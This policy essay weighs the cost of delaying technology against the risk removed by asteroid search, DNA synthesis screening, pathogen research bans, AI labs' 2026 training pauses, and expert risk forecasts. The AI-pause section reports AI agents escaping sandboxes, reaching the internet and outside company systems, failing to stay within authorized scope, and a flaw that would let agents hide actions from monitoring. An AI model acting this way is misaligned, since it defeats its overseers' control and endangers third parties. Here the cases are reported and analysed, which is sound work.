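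Most of that fall reflects better knowledge rather than protection, since the asteroids in the catalogue were never going to hit. The search reduces the actual danger only if it finds an asteroid on a collision course and people then deflect it. The prior chance of finding one was about 1 in 6,300. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, as its inspector general, NASA OIG, notes, but that asteroid was about 160 metres across, and one a kilometre wide would be about 240 times as heavy. In 2014 only $1 million of the yearly budget went to strategies for deflecting an asteroid or evacuating people.

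The search still passes the break-even test easily. If every impact of this size ended humanity and every deflection worked, the search would remove about 0.00016 from cumulative risk over a century. At the growth simulation's rate of 0.001 per year of standstill, that would offset a two-month delay. This far overstates the benefit, because people would probably survive most such impacts. A stricter estimate counts only asteroids above 10 kilometres, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. Ord puts the chance of such an impact at 1 in 1.5 million per century. Removing that risk would offset a delay of about six hours, which is still twenty times the 18 minutes by which the search might have delayed progress. If deflection might fail, this margin shrinks in proportion to its chance of success.

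Later stages of the asteroid search cost more and reduce extinction risk less. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90 percent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Such an object could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity as a whole. Astronomers had found only 10 percent by 2014. Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids* counts 10,398 found, out of the roughly 25,000 that NASA believes exist. The next search telescope, NEO Surveyor, has a development budget of $1.2 billion, and NASA expects it to be ready to launch by June 2028. It may well be worth the money for the cities it could save, rather than for any reduction in extinction risk. A catalogue of nearby objects also misses long-period comets, which come from the outer solar system with little warning.

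### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Watching for asteroids on a collision course with Earth doesn't interfere with anyone's work, because nobody has a use for them. Synthetic DNA is harder to police. Laboratories order it every day to develop vaccines, crops and drugs, but a few sequences could help someone build a pathogen.

A DNA supplier compares each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. A match often poses no danger, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a specialist has to review flagged orders and may ask the customer what the DNA is for. The measure fits the danger well, since refusing an order leaves the rest of the laboratory's work alone.

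Screening in the United States was voluntary at first, with government guidance from 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made it a condition of federal life sciences funding that scientists buy only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to check sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Further changes were due in October 2026, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but never took effect in that form. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

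The new policy is stricter than the old one. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a security non-profit, describes its main terms:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
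- Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized.
- A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution.

The policy comes into force in stages until October 2027, so in December 2026 most of it is still a plan. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, reports further doubts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objects that orders below 50 nucleotides are not checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points to the many benchtop machines already in laboratories, which the policy encourages but does not require makers to buy back. She adds that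 people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA made from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls compulsory verification real progress, but he is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do its part.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, has long said that they account for about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The share of companies that screen matters more, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. ChinaTalk, which proposes adding screening to the agenda of American and Chinese talks on AI,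 reports that about 34 percent of suppliers are in China.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also lists New Zealand and suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This incentive could work better once the rules also cover private buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend the rules to those buyers, and NTI wants legislators to merge the bills early in 2027.

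Suppliers seldom publish what screening costs per order. At least two non-profit groups offer free screening software, so most of the cost is staff time. If the software flags one order in twenty, and a specialist who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each flagged order, screening would cost an average of $2.50 per order. That is a small addition to the price of a gene that costs a few hundred dollars, but it would add a quarter to the price of a short $10 strand. The move from 200 to 50 nucleotides means screening many such strands, and short sequences are also more likely to match something dangerous by chance.

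The delay from screening can matter more to science than the money it costs. If a laboratory places ten orders a year, one after another, and a flag holds an order for two days, the laboratory loses one day a year on average, or about 0.3 percent of its time. If a tenth of the world's research lost that much time waiting for DNA orders, technology would advance about 0.03 percent more slowly. By the break-even rule from the growth model, screening would then have to remove 0.03 percent of the total danger. If engineered pathogens make up a tenth of that danger, screening would have to prevent about one in 300 such catastrophes. These inputs are invented, but the real ones would have to be many times worse before the delay became a serious objection.

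The industry's behaviour also suggests that the burden is light. Large American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole domestic market, according to NTI. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening. The suppliers' endorsement is only moderate evidence, because firms that already screen gain when the law makes their rivals pay for it too. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents that gain as an argument for the law.

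The evidence that risk has fallen is weaker. In a test with the FBI's approval, researchers from Esvelt's group at MIT placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. So in 2023 voluntary screening was still stopping few determined customers. A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its developers patched it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. Screening can evidently improve quickly once somebody tests it, which is a good reason for NIST's planned tests. Nobody knows how many attackers screening has deterred, or whether there were any. The only figures for its effect on the chance of a pandemic are expert forecasts.

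### Stopping research on dangerous pathogens

Screening lets scientists decide what to study, but since 2014 the US government has also tried to stop some gain-of-function studies altogether. This research alters an infectious agent so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. But an altered virus could escape, or someone could copy it.

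In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House halted new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists to voluntarily stop existing work of this kind. *Nature* reported in 2017 that the pause initially affected 21 projects and that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, later let 10 of them continue.

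The exemptions show how hard it was to define the danger. MERS had killed about a third of the people known to have caught it, but it does not naturally make ordinary mice ill, so researchers were adapting the virus to mice to test vaccines. The pause prohibited this work because it made the virus more harmful in a mammal, though not necessarily more dangerous to people. Scientists complained that the government was holding up work on a vaccine during an active outbreak, and the NIH exempted the mouse studies within months. This brief delay is the clearest loss on record from the pause. Nobody knows what the other 11 projects would have discovered.

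The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began to review risky experiments one by one before funding them. By 2021 it had reviewed only three projects. Critics took this as a sign that most risky work never reached the reviewers, because funding officials decided which proposals to send. Three reviews are too few to tell whether the critics were right or whether very little research is this dangerous.

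In May 2025, the day before a broader review policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices, from May and June 2025, that put the order into effect. In July 2025, *Science* reported that NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including work on tuberculosis that critics considered harmless. It is unclear how many later resumed.

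The White House approved the lasting version of the policy on 20 July 2026, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and planned to implement it in mid-November. Earlier rules relied mainly on a list of pathogens. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), the new policy covers a study of any biological agent if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. Studies that might fall under the ban can still receive funding after a review by the institution, the government and an independent body.

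A list of restricted pathogens is easy to apply, but it misses new pathogens and restricts harmless work on old ones. A rule based on outcomes addresses the danger directly, but experimenters often do not know the outcome beforehand. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in China, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as fast as the original. Officials, scientists and members of Congress argued for years afterwards about whether the results had exceeded that limit. The word "achieves" in the new policy creates the same problem, because an experiment can become forbidden after it has produced the dangerous virus.

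The outcome rule also creates work for scientists whose research nobody suspects of being dangerous. According to Mondaq, institutions must evaluate all their proposed and current life sciences research. The NIH alone funds roughly 50,000 grants. If the evaluation took one working day per grant each year, it would take up about 200 years of researchers' time annually. A complete halt to 21 projects with five people each would take up about half as much. Searching for dangerous projects could therefore delay more science than stopping them, though a short form for obviously safe work would reduce the delay.

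Scientific societies worry more about what the ban will stop. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief would rather invest in safe facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes other experts who make a similar argument. They may be right, but neither side has shown how often such experiments have led to a vaccine or treatment that people would otherwise have lacked. The policy's exemption for developing essential medical products should protect late-stage vaccine work better than the basic research that precedes it.

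Estimates of the risk differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby calculated that a laboratory working on transmissible influenza has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such work, replied that with the safeguards in laboratories like his, the risk was less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The 11 projects that stayed paused for about three years lost some 35 years of work in total. If each carried the yearly risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, the pause avoided a 0.35 to 3.5 percent chance of a pandemic. On Fouchier's figure, it avoided about one chance in a billion.

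Even the higher figure applies only if the research never takes place. The danger comes from doing the experiment (a transition risk), so postponing it from 2015 to 2018 removes little danger unless the laboratory becomes safer in the meantime. A permanent ban avoids this problem, but other countries and private funders can still pay for the work. The July 2026 policy has no rules for privately funded research yet, though it directs an interagency group to consider them.

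### The AI companies' pauses of 2026

In 2026 two AI companies paused some of their own work after AI agents got out of closed test or training environments and reached outside systems. No law required them to do so, whereas in the pathogen cases the government had stopped other people's work. Most of the companies' pauses concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error, often using software tools.

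On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI specified in a September post, *Path to Astra*, that it had halted RL training for two weeks on models close to release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

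OpenAI stopped again after an incident on 20 September, this time extending the pause to training, evaluation and most tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported soon afterwards that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for public release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

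| Measure | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training for models close to release | two weeks | training resumed |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | held until 28 August | the run went ahead |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | several weeks | no public measure of the training lost |
| OpenAI: training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
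| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | open-ended | no new date in the October reports |

OpenAI's September pause in frontier model training lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. As far as public reports show, training has continued into December 2026 without internet access, and GPT-6.1 Astra remains unreleased.

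The pauses were fairly well targeted, since they stopped the activity in which agents had escaped. Anthropic's was the narrowest. OpenAI's September pause also stopped much harmless work, which is understandable when a company does not yet know how an agent got out.

The delay to AI progress is hard to measure, but it cannot have been large. OpenAI's two training pauses with known dates total 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. Even if OpenAI lost all of that time, its rivals kept working. The actual loss was probably smaller, because researchers could prepare the next runs during the pauses. The shelved release deprives customers of a model, but it slows research only if OpenAI needed the revenue or what it would have learned from users.

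Even under the unrealistic assumption that the 25 days of pauses delayed all of the world's technology by 25 days, the delay would add only about 0.00007 to cumulative risk in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. To offset this, the pauses would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by 7 in 100,000. That should seem easy to achieve to anyone who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent or more, provided that the companies used the time well.

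There is some evidence that OpenAI found and repaired weaknesses during its September pause. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own systems that let them move between machines and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these before it resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many websites use, so the repair protects other people as well. None of the other three cases offers such direct evidence.

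But most of this account comes from OpenAI itself. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers said in October that they had not verified this. The September incident also came 23 days after OpenAI had started its largest run, so the August work had left at least one way out. Nobody has shown how far improving containment reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe. A sandbox without holes limits a model's actions during training but does not change how the model would behave after release.

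### Why some measures cost so little

A rough way to compare the cases is to multiply the amount of work a measure delays by the length of the delay, and then consider how much other research depends on that work. In the invented example, DNA screening delays one order in twenty by two days. The pathogen pause held up 11 projects for three years, which was a large setback for the virologists involved but a small one for science. OpenAI's pauses delayed the training of some of the world's most capable AI systems, on which much other research may come to depend, but they slowed progress little, mainly because they were short. A one-year halt at every leading company would slow progress far more, and it would have to improve safety much more to be worthwhile, as in the models of pacing.

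How easily someone can separate dangerous work from useful work also matters. An astronomer can calculate whether an asteroid will hit Earth. A computer can compare a DNA order with a database in seconds, so a person has to judge only the few orders that match. Expert reviewers of pathogen experiments have to guess the results in advance, and the knowledge that makes an experiment dangerous may be the reason for doing it. A reviewer's mistake delays a laboratory by years instead of days. AI training has the same difficulty, because the skill at finding software flaws that helped OpenAI's agents escape also helped the company repair its defences.

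Changing rules does harm beyond that of the rules themselves, as it did for American nuclear reactors. Within twelve years, scientists who study dangerous pathogens have faced a pause, a review system, a replacement that the government withdrew before it began, a new order and now another policy. A young virologist might sensibly choose a different subject, and a count of stopped projects would not include that loss.

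The 2014 pause lasted three years partly because the government began it without a procedure for deciding which experiments could resume, and then had to commission studies and write one. OpenAI could restart after 11 days because it had a list of holes to close and needed nobody's permission. But this also meant that OpenAI, which was losing money while it waited, decided for itself whether the repairs were good enough.

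## Expert forecasts of the risks and of the effect of safeguards

Nobody can count the catastrophes that DNA screening or a pause in AI training has prevented. The break-even test depends on how dangerous the world is while technology stands still and how much of that danger a measure removes. Governments have to rely on people's judgment to estimate both.

### How large the risk is

The 0.1 percent a year in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation comes from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern used it to discount the welfare of future generations for the chance that they would never exist. He didn't derive it from estimates of particular dangers.

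In *The Precipice*, Ord assesses each danger separately and puts the total chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, which averages 0.18 percent a year. Most of that risk comes from AI (one in 10) and engineered pandemics (one in 30). Nuclear war and climate change contribute about one in 1,000 each. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low.

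The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which Clancy took his pathogen forecasts, asked many more people. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 percent. The extinction forecasts correspond to about 0.08 percent a year for the experts and 0.013 percent for the superforecasters.

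Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Ord's total is 16 times the superforecasters' figure and about 2.5 times the experts'. Some of that gap arises because Ord defines the risk differently. He also counts permanent collapse or oppression that leaves people alive, and his century ends in 2120. The break-even test uses a similarly broad definition, so the tournament's extinction forecasts are somewhat too low for it. The tournament's catastrophe forecasts are much too high for the test, because a world that lost a tenth of its people would probably recover.

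### Forecasts for AI

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports results from a December 2024 survey, apparently the last of these. A quarter of researchers put the chance that AI leads to extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1 percent or less, the median was 10 percent, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher still cited a median of about 10 percent. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. He described the figure as the chance that AI "kills us all", which is narrower than extinction or extreme disempowerment.

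*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, 1,321 of whom answered a general question about extinction or disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 percent and their mean as 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The rise in the median from 5 to 10 percent doesn't show that researchers became more worried, because another version of the 2023 question, which asked specifically about a failure to control AI, already had a median of 10 percent.

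The mean is three times the median, so the choice between them matters more than that rise. A government that can't tell which researchers are right, and so gives them equal weight, should use the mean.

Newer polls are small but show the same disagreement. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low, and some thought too little is known for any estimate. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible.

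The most useful recent forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026 on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe, with the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the forecasts made without any assumption about AI progress. This section includes the 2022 tournament figures as history.

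| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2026 panel, experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| 2026 panel, experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 panel, experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

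The fall in the experts' forecast from 12 to 5 percent is poor evidence that the danger has shrunk. The institute asked different people, and the tournament had recruited some of its experts because of their work on existential risk. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, even though four fewer years remained.

The 2026 medians imply that experts put the yearly risk at about 0.07 percent until 2030, 0.09 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.06 percent for the rest of the century. The superforecasters' rates also rise and then fall. This looks like a weak existential risk Kuznets curve, but the decline need not come from richer societies spending more on safety. People who are unsure whether AI is dangerous at all would forecast a similar decline, because each decade without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI is safe.

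Experts think rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress does, which seems to count against the growth argument. Forecasters on both sides explained that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. However, the two scenarios also differ in how capable AI becomes. In 2030, AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The same dangerous systems might still emerge in the slow scenario after 2100, beyond the period the forecast covers.

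The same survey suggests that experts don't expect powerful AI to make nuclear war or pandemics much less deadly this century. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, of which 10 points come from AI. If progress is slow, the risk from AI is 2 percent, which is about 30 percent of the total, so the total should be near 7 percent. Other causes therefore account for about 5 points in both cases, although this is approximate because medians don't combine exactly.

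Debate has not settled the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project with 22 participants. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved far towards the other.

### How much safeguards might help

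Forecasters have put numbers on the effect of safeguards mainly for pandemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' medians:

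| Situation | Yearly risk of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4 percent forecast assumes that AI companies keep their most capable models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and block "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get forbidden answers. It also assumes that governments make DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. On these forecasts, the safeguards together remove two-thirds of the total risk and almost nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The 0.4 percent figure doesn't show what DNA screening would achieve alone.

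An epidemic of this size is far smaller than an existential catastrophe. If one in 1,000 such epidemics ended humanity, the package would reduce cumulative risk by 0.0000085 each year. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, that would offset about three days of general delay per year. In the invented example for DNA screening, the delay was less than three hours a year, so screening would offset its own delay even if it provided only a small part of the package's benefit. Keeping model weights private could delay progress more, because outside researchers use open models in their own work, and nobody in the study estimated that loss.

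A separate calculation suggests a similar danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* concludes that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. This assumes that AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps substantially with the rest of an attack.

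Experts are less hopeful about safeguards against AI dangers in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. On current trends, they saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from each of 18 kinds. With practical safeguards, they still put the chance above 10 percent for five kinds, including dangerous AI capabilities, and above 5 percent for all 24. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so these answers are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

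### How well the forecasters have done

Researchers cannot yet check forecasts for 2100, and could never check a correct forecast of extinction, so they can only check shorter-term forecasts by the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than educated members of the public. This record gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 1 percent chance of extinction to the experts' 6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

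Most participants in the pandemic study thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the institute's standing panel expected AI to have a greater impact by 2040 than it did about nine months earlier.

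Forecasters have also overestimated how much AI helps people in practice. In a randomized trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

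| Share of novices who complete all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was small enough to be due to chance. After hearing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Today's models are stronger than the ones tested, so the trial doesn't show that AI is still useless to novices.

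Before the results, a quarter of these forecasters had put the outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter at 1 percent or more, a 200-fold range. Their median was 0.3 percent, even though AI had by then passed the test that experts in the earlier study had said would raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two studies had mostly different participants and asked slightly different questions, but the mismatch is a reason to distrust answers to "what if" questions, including those about safeguards.

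Experts who underestimate how fast AI will advance don't necessarily underestimate its danger by as much. Someone who expects rapid progress could use the panel's forecast for that case, which is a 10 percent risk by 2100 instead of 5 percent. A larger correction would need another argument, such as that experts misjudge how a powerful AI would behave.

A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out another problem, which is that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict dangerous AI. The 2026 panel does give a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. A low forecast may therefore already include the benefit of safeguards that nobody has adopted yet, and using it to argue against adopting them would be circular.

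### What a one-year delay adds

If all technology stands still for a year, cumulative risk rises by one year's hazard, as in the growth model. The next table, calculated from that rule, shows how much risk a measure must remove to offset such a delay.

| Hazard rate while technology stands still | Risk the measure must remove | Forecasts of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% a year | 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 | tournament superforecasters on extinction |
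| 0.1% a year | 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 | Stern; tournament experts on extinction; Ord (nearly twice as high) |
| 1% a year | 0.01, or 1 in 100 | Evan Hubinger on AI |

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. That averages more than 1 percent a year.

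The required reduction varies a hundredfold. As in the growth model, the hazard rate cancels out if a measure removes a fixed share of all danger, but it matters if a measure reduces one danger while the delay it causes prolongs others.

The result also depends on whether the danger comes from technology that already exists. The forecasts in the table assume that technology keeps advancing, while the test uses the hazard rate that would remain if it stopped. Suppose Hubinger is right and a safety rule would remove 1 percent of the danger he sees, or about 0.001, but would delay technology in general by one year. If the danger comes from AI systems already in use, the delay adds 0.01 to the risk, and the rule does about ten times as much harm as good. If it comes from systems that companies have not built yet, and all other dangers amount to 0.01 percent a year, the delay adds only 0.0001,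 and the rule's benefit is about ten times its harm.

Ord's figures show how large this correction can be. The reader of Aschenbrenner's draft removed the dangers that would disappear if growth stopped, which left a risk of 0.3 to 4 percent a century, or 0.003 to 0.04 percent a year. A year's standstill would therefore add far less risk than the 0.1 percent in the growth simulation implies. The tournament's superforecasters saw less danger overall but expected more of it from existing weapons. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 9 percent, of which nuclear war made up 4 points and AI about 2.

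The split between existing and future danger from AI changes as companies build stronger systems. A standstill in 2022 would have left the world with hardly any dangerous AI, while a standstill now would leave it with agents that have already broken into an outside company's systems.
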